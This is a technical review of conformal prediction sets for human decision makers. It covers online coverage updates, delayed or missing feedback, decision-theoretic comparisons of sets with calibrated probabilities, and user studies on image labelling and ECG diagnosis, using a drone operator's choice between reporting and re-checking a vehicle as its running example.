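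Gui and colleagues measure how strict a guarantee is by how fast the permitted gap from target coverage shrinks. This gap is proportional to T to the power of −β, where T is the number of cases, so a larger β is stricter. For β up to 1/2, they show that a method can keep the long-run guarantee and still match the accuracy of ordinary split conformal prediction on stable data, apart from constant factors. Above 1/2, the extra error grows with β. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size has a β of 1, the strictest case.

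The proposed method shows ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the running count of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. A permitted gap of 1/√T, for example, would be 3.2 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1 point after 10,000. For an operator, sets that don't fluctuate without reason are probably worth a slightly looser average. The result describes how errors grow over long runs, but doesn't show how much steadier the sets would be on any particular stream of images.

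### When the true label comes late or never

All these updates require knowing, after each case, whether the set contained the true label. A company forecasting electricity demand soon finds out, but an operator who reports a vehicle may learn what it was days later or never. Some methods relax this requirement. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) includes a version that accepts answers up to a fixed number of rounds late and discards any that arrive after that. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the system can track only some of the cases still awaiting an answer and selects which ones to follow. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the true label becomes known only when the set contains it. *Online Conformal Prediction with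 Corrupted Feedback* (2026) allows for feedback that is sometimes wrong.

Using the operator's answers as the true labels would be a serious mistake in a strict system, which accepts only answers from the set. Every answer would count as a hit, even when the set did not contain the true label, so the working rate would keep rising and the sets would keep shrinking until many were empty.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to how late the answers arrive. El Halabi and Brandt show that if each answer arrives ten cases late, the update splits into ten interleaved sequences, each learning from every tenth case. For the earlier example of 1,000 cases and a step size of 0.05, the limit on the gap between actual and target coverage grows from 0.019 to 0.19, so an operator expecting 90% coverage is guaranteed only at least 71%.

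In their simulations, coverage generally fell further after a sudden change when delays were longer, but it did not always take longer to recover. After a jump of four standard deviations, recovery took 131 cases with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. The researchers had chosen the best step size for each delay, and the longest delays called for larger steps. They also found that the effect of a delay depends on how long conditions persist. If patches of haze last for 5 images and answers arrive 10 images later, each correction comes after the haze that caused it has passed.

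*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the system gets no feedback on whether the sets it shows are right. For each input, the system either shows a set or requests the true label. It chooses at random when to request a label, so the labelled inputs are a fair sample of the whole stream, and it uses each one to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed. An operator's system could similarly send one in 20 images, chosen at random, to an expert, if the expert can identify the object.

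Skalse and colleagues tested their method on requests to AI language models, which a classifier sorted into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained on ordinary requests, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on requests reworded to evade it. Their method obtained labels for about 5% of the requests, while adaptive conformal inference received all of them. Adaptive conformal inference gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the researchers found the difference surprisingly small given how few labels their method used.

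The formal guarantee is weak with so few labels. With the 8,584 ordinary requests and 32 candidate thresholds, the method guarantees expected coverage of at least the chosen setting minus 23 percentage points, so even the most cautious setting, 100%, guarantees only 77%. This calculation counts each request for a label as a miss. Coverage in the tests was higher than the guarantee, but an operator's system that relied on this method would still need its own trial on realistic images.

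### Reading sets that change over time

In a system with a fixed threshold, a long list means the image was hard for the classifier. If the threshold changes during use, a long list may only mean that the system left the correct label out of a recent list. In the earlier table, a clear picture of a tank with a softmax value of 0.93 would get {tank} as case 2 and all six labels as case 4. An operator who treats long lists as a warning about the image would look for a problem in that picture when there is none.

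Short lists could mislead the operator more dangerously than long ones. After 20 hits in a row, the working rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the set for the ambiguous image shrinks to {tank}. The operator loses two plausible alternatives even though the image is no clearer.

The technical results give reason to take seriously the risk of misleading an operator. Gibbs and Candès warned in 2021 that large swings in the working rate may be undesirable. In the ImageNet experiment, coverage swung with a fixed step size even though the photographs were in random order, so the swings didn't reflect any change in conditions. Neither paper tested how people read the resulting sets, so they don't show how often an operator would be misled.

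A designer could show the current working rate beside the set, although this would give the operator another number to interpret. Updating the threshold only between shifts would keep the meaning of a long or short list constant during each shift, but it would delay the system's response to a change in the weather.

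## What decision theory says about sets and probabilities

An operator who sees the set {tank, ambulance} still has to decide what to do about the vehicle. Suppose the operator can either report it as hostile or ask for a second look, perhaps from another drone. Reporting an ambulance as hostile carries a loss of 100 units, because someone may fire on it. Asking for a second look at a tank carries a loss of 20, because the tank may get away. The other two outcomes carry no loss.

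The same prediction set can appear for two pictures even when the probability that the vehicle is an ambulance is 0.10 in one and 0.45 in the other. The expected loss of an action is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so it can differ between the two pictures.

| Chance of an ambulance | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from a second look | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
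| 0.10 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | Report |
| 0.45 | 0.45 × 100 = 45 | 0.55 × 20 = 11 | Second look |

The two choices are equally good when 100p = 20(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. An operator with a calibrated probability only has to compare it with that threshold. The set doesn't show whether the probability for the picture is above or below 17%.

### The value of a signal

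Hullman and colleagues use statistical decision theory to compare displays like these. A decision problem has a state s (what the vehicle is), a choice of actions a, and a loss L(a, s) for each combination. The operator also receives a signal v, which is whatever the display shows. An ideal decision maker knows how often each signal occurs with each state, and uses this to work out the probability of every state given the signal:

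p(s | v) = p(v, s) / Σ p(v, s′), summed over all states s′

They then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of the signal is the average loss this saves, compared with knowing only how common each state is and taking the same action every time:

value of signal = average loss without it − average loss with it

Hullman and colleagues prefer measuring expected loss to counting correct answers. A doctor who judges melanoma the most likely explanation of a picture has judged soundly even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis, but counting correct answers would record an error. It also treats every error as equally bad.

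Suppose every vehicle is either a tank or an ambulance and the classifier's scores are calibrated. Out of every 100 pictures, 20 have an ambulance probability of 0.05, 60 have 0.10 and 20 have 0.45, so 16 of the vehicles are ambulances. The table compares the displays, assuming that the nonconformity score is one minus the softmax score and that there are plenty of calibration images.

| Display | Pictures that get {tank, ambulance} | Coverage | Average loss | Value |
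|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.0 | 0 |
| Sets, 80% target | None | 84% | 16.0 | 0 |
| Sets, 90% target | The 20 at 0.45 | 93% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Sets, 95% target | The 80 at 0.10 or 0.45 | 99% | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibrated probabilities | | | 9.2 | 6.8 |

Coverage exceeds the targets because many pictures have tied scores. At the 80% target, every picture gets {tank}, so the sets are as short as possible but don't help the operator decide. At 95%, 15 of the 80 vehicles with two-label sets (18.75%) are ambulances. That is just above the 17% cutoff, so the ideal operator asks for a second look at all 80, including the 60 that it would be better to report.

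The 90% sets match the probabilities only because their threshold falls between 0.10 and 0.45. If a second look at a tank cost 8 instead of 20, the cutoff would fall to about 7%, and the 95% sets would be the right ones. The same probabilities would work for either cost. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, a 2026 paper, connects smaller sets with a general measure of information, but the 80% sets show that a smaller set need not help with a particular decision.

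A calibrated probability isn't necessarily useful. Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input and always giving the overall frequencies. A display that read "ambulance, 16%" for every picture would have no value to an operator.

Full calibration is also hard to achieve with many labels because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the data it requires grows exponentially with the number of labels. But operators may not need full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that someone choosing among m actions to minimise expected loss is justified in acting as if the forecasts were correct once they pass m checks. In the example, engineers would check the forecasts separately for pictures that lead to a report and pictures that lead to a second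 look. Ambulances should make up 8.75% of the first group and 45% of the second.

### The case for guarding against the worst

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, defend sets for someone with a different aim, which is to get the lowest possible limit on the loss that holds with probability 1 − α. In finance, this limit is called value at risk.

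For someone who knows only the set and its coverage, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy against the least favourable data is a worst-case rule, provided α is below 50%:

choose the action a with the smallest value of: largest L(a, y) among the labels y in the set

When the set is {tank, ambulance}, the worst possible loss is 100 from reporting and 20 from a second look, so under the rule the operator takes a second look at both pictures. For the picture at 0.10, the operator accepts an expected loss of 18 instead of 10 to rule out a loss of 100.

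The guarantee follows from coverage. Whenever the set contains the true label, the loss can't exceed the worst-case loss over the labels in the set. With 95% coverage, this bound therefore holds at least 95% of the time, averaged over all pictures.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even someone who knew all the probabilities could do no better, by this standard, than apply the rule to a well-chosen set. Simeone gives a short version of the argument for a single picture. He starts with the action that has the lowest value at risk and collects every label whose loss under that action is no higher than that value. By the definition of value at risk, those labels have a combined probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a valid set, and the action's worst-case loss in that set is no higher than its value at risk.

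The right set depends on the costs, so engineers have to know them before they build it. It need not consist of the labels on one side of a score threshold, as ordinary conformal sets do. The choice of error rate, α, matters too. If α is 10%, the operator may disregard a 10% chance of an ambulance, and reporting the first vehicle then has the better value at risk. This would be true even if hitting an ambulance cost a million units, because value at risk doesn't account for how bad the excluded outcomes are.

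Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this weakness. They return to expected loss and ask how high it could be if all the operator knows is that the set contains the true label with probability 1 − α:

highest expected loss = worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss in the set)

The second term is zero if the worst loss outside the set is smaller than the worst loss inside it. For the set {tank} with α = 0.05, reporting scores 0.05 × 100 = 5 and a second look scores 20, so the operator should report. If the loss from hitting an ambulance were 1,000, reporting would score 50, and the operator should ask for a second look even though the set doesn't include an ambulance. Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule, the operator would still report. The formula assumes 95% coverage for each individual picture, which no method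 can guarantee without assumptions about the data. Wang and Dobriban therefore tested how well the formula worked with ordinary coverage.

Both teams used chest X-rays classed as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. Software chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. In the experiment by Kiyani and colleagues, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the best average result but meant taking no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their method cut that share to below 10% at a 2% error rate, while the average result fell by less than 5%.

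The losses they chose probably explain part of that difference. Taking no action for a COVID-19 patient was 10 units worse than the best action, while unnecessary tests on a healthy person had a loss of 6. If a patient either has COVID-19 or is healthy, minimising expected loss means doing nothing until the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. A hospital that considers it a critical mistake to leave a COVID-19 patient untreated should assign that mistake a higher loss.

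Wang and Dobriban repeated the experiment with the cost of serious mistakes multiplied by ten, which lowers that cutoff to about 6%. The average loss of the earlier worst-case method rose sharply at higher error rates. Their method stayed stable and nearly matched the average loss from acting on calibrated probabilities. Sets are therefore a sound choice for someone who wants a limit that holds 95% of the time, but these experiments give no reason to prefer them for reducing average loss.

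Both methods assume that the action doesn't change the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to cases where it does, such as when a vehicle flees from an approaching drone. The system then needs a separate prediction set for each action.

### How people may use a set

Few operators will work through a table of losses. Hullman and colleagues list several ways people may use a prediction set, and participants in an experiment described later reported using some of them. The table below applies each one to the set {tank, ambulance} from a system with a 95% coverage target.

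| Use of the set | What the operator does | Assumed chance of an ambulance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of past records | Knows how often this set has turned out to be an ambulance | 18.75% | Second look |
| Checking a judgement | Expected nine tanks for every ambulance, and sees both labels in the set | 9.5% | Report |
| Narrowing the options | Examines the picture for signs of these two vehicles only | Depends on the picture | Either |
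| Treating members as equally likely | Divides the probability evenly | 50% | Second look |
| Guarding against the worst | Compares the worst results | Not used | Second look |

The 9.5% comes from an operator who gives the whole set a 95% chance and divides it according to prior expectations:

chance of a label in the set = (1 − α) × prior chance of that label / total prior chance of the labels in the set

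An operator who had expected three tanks for every ambulance would get about 24% and ask for a second look. Two people could therefore see the same display and act differently. Their calculation is also wrong, because it applies the average coverage to one particular set. Some people may also give weight to labels that resemble those in the set, such as an armoured carrier when the set contains a tank.

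Narrowing the options makes sense when attention is limited. Checking 1,000 possible labels is so much work that a sensible person would check only a few, and could use a prediction set to choose them. A set saves much less effort when there are only six vehicle types.

How much a long set reduces an operator's accuracy depends on the operator's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme kinds of operator. An expert recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, so if every set is the same size, the guesser's accuracy is the coverage divided by that size. With 90% coverage and three labels per set, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. Raising coverage always helps the expert but can hurt the guesser if the sets get much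 larger.

Some of these habits could be worse than ignoring the set. Suppose 75 of the 100 pictures had an ambulance probability of 0.10 and only 5 had 0.45. Ambulances would make up about 12% of the vehicles with two-label sets, and reporting all of those vehicles would give an average loss of 12.2. An operator who guarded against the worst outcome, or treated both labels as equally likely, would ask for a second look every time, for an average loss of 17.6. Hullman and colleagues say that, depending on the setting, people who misread sets may do better or worse than an ideal decision maker with no display.

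### When the operator knows something the model doesn't

Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions when the operator has no information beyond what the model uses, although concerns about liability may keep a person in charge. Organisations often want a human involved because that person may know more than the model. This creates a difficulty for both probabilities and sets.

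In a hypothetical batch of 100 pictures, each vehicle has a calibrated ambulance probability of 0.10. For 20 of the pictures, the operator has heard by radio that a medical convoy is due. Ambulances make up 8 of those 20 vehicles and 2 of the other 80. The score is correct on average, but the real chance is 40% with the radio message and 2.5% without it. An operator who followed the score alone would report every vehicle, for an average loss of 10. Asking for a second look only when a convoy was due would cut the average loss to 4.4.

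Coverage has the same limitation, because it averages over times with and without a convoy. If someone records the convoy schedule, engineers can calibrate the scores or sets separately for each situation. They can't do this for knowledge that the operator never records, such as a feeling that the traffic looks unusual.

A sensible operator might combine the score with their own suspicion, becoming more cautious as either rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can fail even with perfectly calibrated scores, as the following figures show.

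| Model's ambulance score | Operator's suspicion | Pictures | Ambulances | Actual share | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 80 | 4 | 5% | Report |
| 10% | High | 20 | 6 | 30% | Second look |
| 20% | Low | 50 | 15 | 30% | Second look |
| 20% | High | 50 | 5 | 10% | Report |

The scores are calibrated, since ambulances make up 10 of the first 100 pictures and 20 of the second 100. The operator's suspicion is also slightly informative overall. Yet when suspicion is high, the best choice is to take a second look at a score of 10% and to report at a score of 20%. This could happen if some tanks carried painted red crosses that misled both the operator and the model. An operator who became more cautious as the score rose would not discover this policy.

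Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a remedy called "human-alignment", which requires that the actual chance should never fall when both the score and the person's confidence rise. Engineers can achieve it by calibrating the scores separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the display would then show 5%, 30%, 30% and 10% for the four rows. The operator would have to state a suspicion before seeing the score, which takes time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment makes the best policy easier to learn.

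In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the two researchers tested the idea with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's estimate and could change their guess. The estimates were perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the software varied which cards players saw, which changed how well their confidence aligned with the AI's.

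When players first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with estimates recalibrated to players' confidence. Recalibration improved final guesses by only about 2 points, with strong evidence only for rounds in which the first guess had been right. Recalibration is closer to what engineers could do in practice, since they can adjust the scores but not what the operator has seen.

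### Showing the set with its scores

A designer could display {tank 90%, ambulance 10%} for one picture and {tank 55%, ambulance 45%} for the other. If the scores are calibrated, they show the operator how likely each label is, which the set alone does not. An ideal decision maker who saw all six calibrated scores would have no use for the set, because the system computes it from those scores and a single threshold.

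Real operators may still benefit from the set. Hullman and colleagues suggest that people who round large probabilities up to certainty may vary their actions more when they see sets. An operator who reads "tank, 90%" as "tank" would at least see "ambulance" in the set. The set also offers some protection when the scores are poorly calibrated, since its coverage doesn't depend on their being well calibrated. However, showing raw scores beside the labels could weaken that protection. If an overconfident model displayed {tank 98%, ambulance 2%}, the operator might dismiss "ambulance", even though it was included on the basis of the calibration data.

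Neither the set nor the scores show how much evidence supports them. A 10% chance of an ambulance could be based on thousands of similar pictures or on almost none. Simeone describes an alternative in which the system gives a range of plausible probabilities and the decision maker chooses the action whose highest expected loss across that range is smallest. If the chance of an ambulance could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the highest expected loss is 30 from reporting and 19 from a second look, so the operator should take the second look. A single estimate of 10% would have favoured reporting.

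The available evidence bears only indirectly on showing sets and probabilities together. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that the usefulness of sets was linked to their size, presumably because longer lists take more mental effort. Adding a number to each label would increase that effort. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. In the paper's own experiment, adjusting calibrated scores with prospect theory, a model of how people weigh risks and probabilities, improved decisions. Printing accurate scores beside the labels would solve the ideal decision maker's problem, but a designer would still have to test whether operators act on the scores correctly.

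## Experiments comparing sets with a single answer or score

Only a few trials have shown prediction sets to one group of people and single answers to another, and compared how often each group was right. In a very small early trial, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 30 people online to say what each of 18 small photographs from CIFAR-100 showed. Half saw the model's top answer beside the photograph, and the other half saw a set with a 90% coverage target, built with RAPS, a score that penalises low-ranked labels.

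The researchers chose six photographs at each of three levels of difficulty for the model. They selected them so that the top answer was right for four of the six at each level, or 12 of 18 overall, while the sets contained the true label for all 18. Despite this advantage, the people who saw sets were no more accurate.

| Measure | Top answer | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all photographs | 76% | 76% |
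| Correct answers, easiest third | 90% | 87% |
| Correct answers, hardest third | 64% | 66% |
| Usefulness of the predictions (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 10) | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the model (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 8.0 |

With 15 people in each group, the overall accuracy figures have margins of error of about 5 percentage points, so sets could be up to 7 points better or worse. The differences in trust and usefulness are too large to be due to chance. The gap in usefulness came mainly from harder photographs. On the easiest third, people who saw sets rated their own confidence higher than the others did (8.8 against 7.9) but were not more accurate.

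The wording on the screen may explain part of the difference in trust. People in the set group read that the classifier was "90% sure" that the true answer was in the list. That figure is an average over all images, but the wording presented it as if it applied to a single image. The other group read only the top prediction, with no score, so the trial doesn't show how a set compares with a confidence score.

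The figures above don't support the statement in Babbar and colleagues' abstract that sets seem to improve performance over the top answer alone. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites the work as evidence that sets can raise human accuracy, which the figures also don't support.

A second experiment, with 60 new participants and 15 photographs, compared two kinds of set and did find a difference in accuracy. One group saw ordinary RAPS sets. The other group got no suggestion from the model on three photographs and shorter sets on the other twelve. Accuracy was 67% with the ordinary sets and 76% with the alternative.

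On those three photographs, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels. For a picture of a forest, for example, the set was {willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard}. People who saw these sets gave one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. Three photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but operators who follow the set this closely will make an error almost every time it omits the true label.

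### A trial with four displays

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 600 people in the United States, 150 assigned to each of four displays. The first group saw no predictions. The second saw the model's top answer with its softmax value, and the third saw the ten highest-ranked answers with their softmax values. The fourth saw a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target, which listed the labels in order of the model's confidence but without scores.

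Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs for a fixed payment plus 25 cents per correct answer. The system was lenient, meaning people could give an answer that was not displayed. They could search all 1,000 labels by keyword or through a tree of categories, and view an example picture for any label.

The classifier's top answer was right on 82.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. To make its predictions less reliable, the researchers corrupted some photographs with snow, frost or one of three kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. Every participant saw 4 clean photographs and 12 corrupted ones, drawn from a pool of 80.

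The researchers also sorted the photographs by difficulty. A photograph counted as easy if the classifier gave its true label a softmax value above about 0.49, so "easy" means easy for the model and not necessarily for a person. Within each level of difficulty, they separated photographs with shorter sets from those with longer ones. The table shows how often each display contained the true label, with ten photographs per row.

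| Photographs | Average set size | Top answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, easy, shorter sets | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, easy, longer sets | 19.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Clean, hard, longer sets | 51.5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted, easy, shorter sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, easy, longer sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
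| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

(One passage in the paper gives 2.6 and 19.5 as the average sizes for the hard clean photographs, but those are the figures for the easy ones.)

People labelled 41% of the photographs correctly with no predictions, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with the prediction set. All three displays clearly helped a lot, but the set's lead over the top answer was only 3 points. With about 2,400 answers per group, chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large.

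The lead seems even smaller given how often each display contained the true label. For the mix of photographs that each person saw, the top answer was right 57.5% of the time, the list of ten contained the true label 77% of the time, and the set contained it 95% of the time. People who saw a set instead of the top answer were shown the true label far more often but gained little from it, probably because they had to find it among an average of 34 labels.

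### Where sets helped and where they hurt

The totals are similar, but the results differ greatly between kinds of photograph. The next table gives the researchers' estimates of accuracy for people using each display, with the two set sizes combined for the easy corrupted photographs.

| Photographs | Top answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
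| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted photographs, the top answer was always right, and all three displays contained the true label. People who saw only the top answer usually accepted it. People who saw a set also had wrong labels to consider, and their accuracy was 10 points lower. The tendency was the same on the easy clean photographs.

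List length doesn't fully explain the loss. The shorter sets for easy corrupted photographs averaged five labels, but people did no better with them than others did with ten labels and their scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people choose. The true label had a softmax value of at least 0.49 on these photographs, so it would have stood out to anyone who could see the scores. In the set, it was only the first label on the list. The researchers changed both the number of labels and the presence of scores, so the trial can't separate the two effects or show whether a set with scores would have avoided the loss.

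Sets did better on the hard photographs. When the photographs were clean and the sets averaged eight labels, people who saw sets were right 74.2% of the time. That was almost 19 points higher than for people who saw the top answer and about 10 points higher than for those who saw a list of ten, although the margins of error for the comparison with the list overlap. But when the sets for hard clean photographs averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy was only 52.8%. Across clean photographs, the true label was in the set for 60% of the wrong answers from set users, and in the list for 80% of the wrong answers from people who saw ten labels.

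On the hard corrupted photographs, both shorter and longer sets had an advantage over the top answer and the list of ten. The top answer was almost always wrong and the list of ten often left out the true label, while 90% of the sets contained it. Even so, people who saw the sets found the right answer only about half the time.

The sets look less useful when compared with no help. On hard corrupted photographs with shorter sets, people without predictions were right 23.6% of the time, against 45.1% for people given the set. On those with longer sets, people without predictions were right 52.2% of the time, slightly more than the 51.1% for people given a list of about 91 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases. They could not explain why people did so well unaided on these photographs. Each group had only ten photographs, so a few recognisable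 objects could account for it.

The researchers also measured how far each answer was from the right one, in steps through the tree of categories. For an operator, calling an armoured carrier a tank would be a smaller error than calling it a bus. On hard corrupted photographs with shorter sets, people's answers averaged 4.2 steps from the true label when they saw the set, 4.8 when they saw ten answers, 5.7 with no help and 6.2 when they saw only the top answer. Seeing a wrong top answer therefore seems to have made people's answers less accurate than they would have been without help.

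### How the mix of images decides the result

Because sets helped on hard photographs and hurt on easy ones, the overall result depends on how many of each the researchers included. For corrupted photographs, the top answer led by 10.1 points on easy ones, while the set led by an average of 19.2 points on hard ones. If h is the share that are hard, the set comes out ahead when:

19.2 × h > 10.1 × (1 − h)

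This is true when h is more than about 34%. The researchers set h at 50%, so half the photographs were hard and half were easy in both the corrupted and clean groups. People labelled 63% of the corrupted photographs correctly with the set and 59% with the top answer. For the clean photographs, the figures were 73% and 74%.

Hard photographs made up half of the trial, but the counts in the paper imply that they would have made up roughly a quarter of all the clean ImageNet photographs and 60% to 80% of those with severe corruption. A typical clean collection would therefore probably have favoured the top answer more than the trial did. The choice of display would also matter less often there than in the trial, since 13,967 of the 25,000 clean test photographs had a set with at most one label.

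The researchers sorted the photographs into easy and hard using the true label, which a system in use doesn't have. A system that showed single answers for easy images and sets for hard ones would have to estimate difficulty from its own scores, which are least reliable when the images have changed. An engineer could more realistically choose a display for each known condition, such as clear weather or haze, after measuring how often the top answer is wrong in each.

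### Time, price and strategy

Participants took about 20 minutes on average to label the 16 photographs. Those who saw ten answers or a set took slightly longer than those who saw the top answer or nothing. No participant had a time limit, but an operator who has to report a vehicle within seconds might not get through a long list, so large sets may be a bigger drawback in urgent work than they were in this trial.

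At the end, the researchers asked people how much they would pay to have the same display for another 16 photographs. The average was $1.84 for ten answers, $1.78 for the set and $1.70 for the top answer, with widely overlapping margins of error. The displays had earned people between $0.86 and $0.98 extra, based on the difference in accuracy from the group with no help, so people overvalued all three by about the same amount. Sets got higher ratings in the earlier trial, but people did not clearly value them more here, perhaps because those who saw single answers also saw a score this time.

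Most participants described how they reached their answers, and about 81% of those with a prediction display said they consulted it. Among people who saw sets, about 39% said they read the predictions first, then checked them against their own judgement, while 23% formed an idea first, then looked for it in the set. Another 10% used the set only when they could not recognise the object. Of the 26 who said they trusted the predictions, half focused on the labels at the top of the list. They treated the set as a ranking, although the screen did not show how much more likely the first label was than the fifth.

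On clean photographs, 90% of the people shown sets and 95% of those shown ten answers always chose a label that was on the screen, compared with 39% of those shown only the top answer. The top-answer group also used the category tree most, with 60% mentioning it, compared with less than 30% in each of the other two groups. On corrupted photographs, 48% of the people shown sets still took every answer from the set, compared with 25% of those shown ten answers and 3% of those shown the top answer. A longer list apparently makes people less inclined to look beyond it, which is useful as long as the list contains the true label.

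### Weak scores and intact coverage

The sets in this trial contained the true label for 95% of the 40 corrupted photographs, exactly the target rate. Coverage was lower across all the photographs with the same kinds of corruption, at 91% for one kind of blur, 86% for snow, 76% for frost and 72% to 73% for the other two kinds of blur. The misses must fall almost entirely on hard photographs, because the true label is at or near the top of the ranking on easy ones. For the most damaging blur, coverage of the hard photographs would then be only about 65%, compared with 90% for the hard photographs in the trial.

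The result for hard corrupted photographs therefore applies to sets that grow to maintain their coverage. It doesn't show what happens when the images change and coverage falls, as it did in the ImageNet tests by Correia and Louizos. Zhang and colleagues leave this question for later work. Participants tended to answer from the set, which suggests that they would lose accuracy quickly, but none of them faced that situation often enough in this trial to tell.

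The other displays were also at a disadvantage because they used softmax scores that were unreliable on corrupted photographs. The classifier's scores were well calibrated on clean photographs, but the researchers did not recalibrate them for the corrupted ones. Temperature scaling on similar corrupted photographs might have made the scores more reliable. The top answer would still have been wrong on 19 of the 20 hard corrupted photographs, but people might have ignored it if its score had been lower. On those photographs, people with no predictions outperformed people with the top answer by 7 points in one group and 11 in the other, which gives a rough idea of how much ignoring it could have helped.

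The researchers propose comparing sets with recalibrated scores. No one has yet run this comparison, so the advantage of sets on hard corrupted photographs has been shown only against scores that had not been recalibrated, a fix that a careful engineer would have tried first.

### Evidence from doctors

In both trials, members of the public labelled everyday objects. An operator is more like a doctor, who has training and works with a limited list of possibilities. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested 62 cardiologists on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each recording, and the other a set of possible diagnoses.

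Cardiologists were more accurate with sets than with single answers. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.53 for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average doctor with sets did better than about 70% of those with single answers, and a d of 0.67 means about 75%. These are moderate to fairly large effects, but they don't show how many more recordings the doctors read correctly.

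The doctors also received short written explanations of the advice, which improved accuracy further (d = 0.62). Carreiro (2024), who presented the study earlier in *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*, adds that human experts wrote the explanations, which helped only in the more complex cases. The cardiologists came from several Portuguese institutions.

The trial by Folgado and colleagues is the best evidence so far that professionals can benefit from sets, but the advice did not come from a working conformal system. It used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which researchers prepare the output that a machine would normally produce. The result depends on how long they made the sets, how often they included the right diagnosis, and how often they made the single answer wrong. A real system might produce longer sets or miss more diagnoses. The trial supports using a short list for difficult cases,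 but it does not show how well any particular method for building one performs.

An earlier ECG trial shows how much such choices matter. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 30 junior doctors in the Czech Republic to read the same 100 recordings three times. In one round the doctors had no suggestions, and in another they had a single suggested diagnosis, deliberately made wrong for half the recordings. In the last round, they had to choose from a list of four diagnoses, which was not a conformal set but always included the right one.

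When the single suggestion was wrong, the 15 doctors training in cardiology accepted it 31% of the time, and the 15 from other specialties accepted it 42% of the time. Both groups were less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with none. Overall, doctors did better with the list of four than with single suggestions. Novotny and colleagues attribute this difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Doctors were less confident with the list than with a single suggestion, but their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

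The design favoured the list, however. The list always contained the right diagnosis, while the single suggestion was right only half the time. Doctors picking at random from the list would have been right on a quarter of the recordings. They also always saw the list last, after seeing each recording twice. Doctors did better with a correct single suggestion than with the list. In the researchers' statistical model, a correct single suggestion multiplied the odds of a right reading by 10.9, compared with 4.4 for the list.

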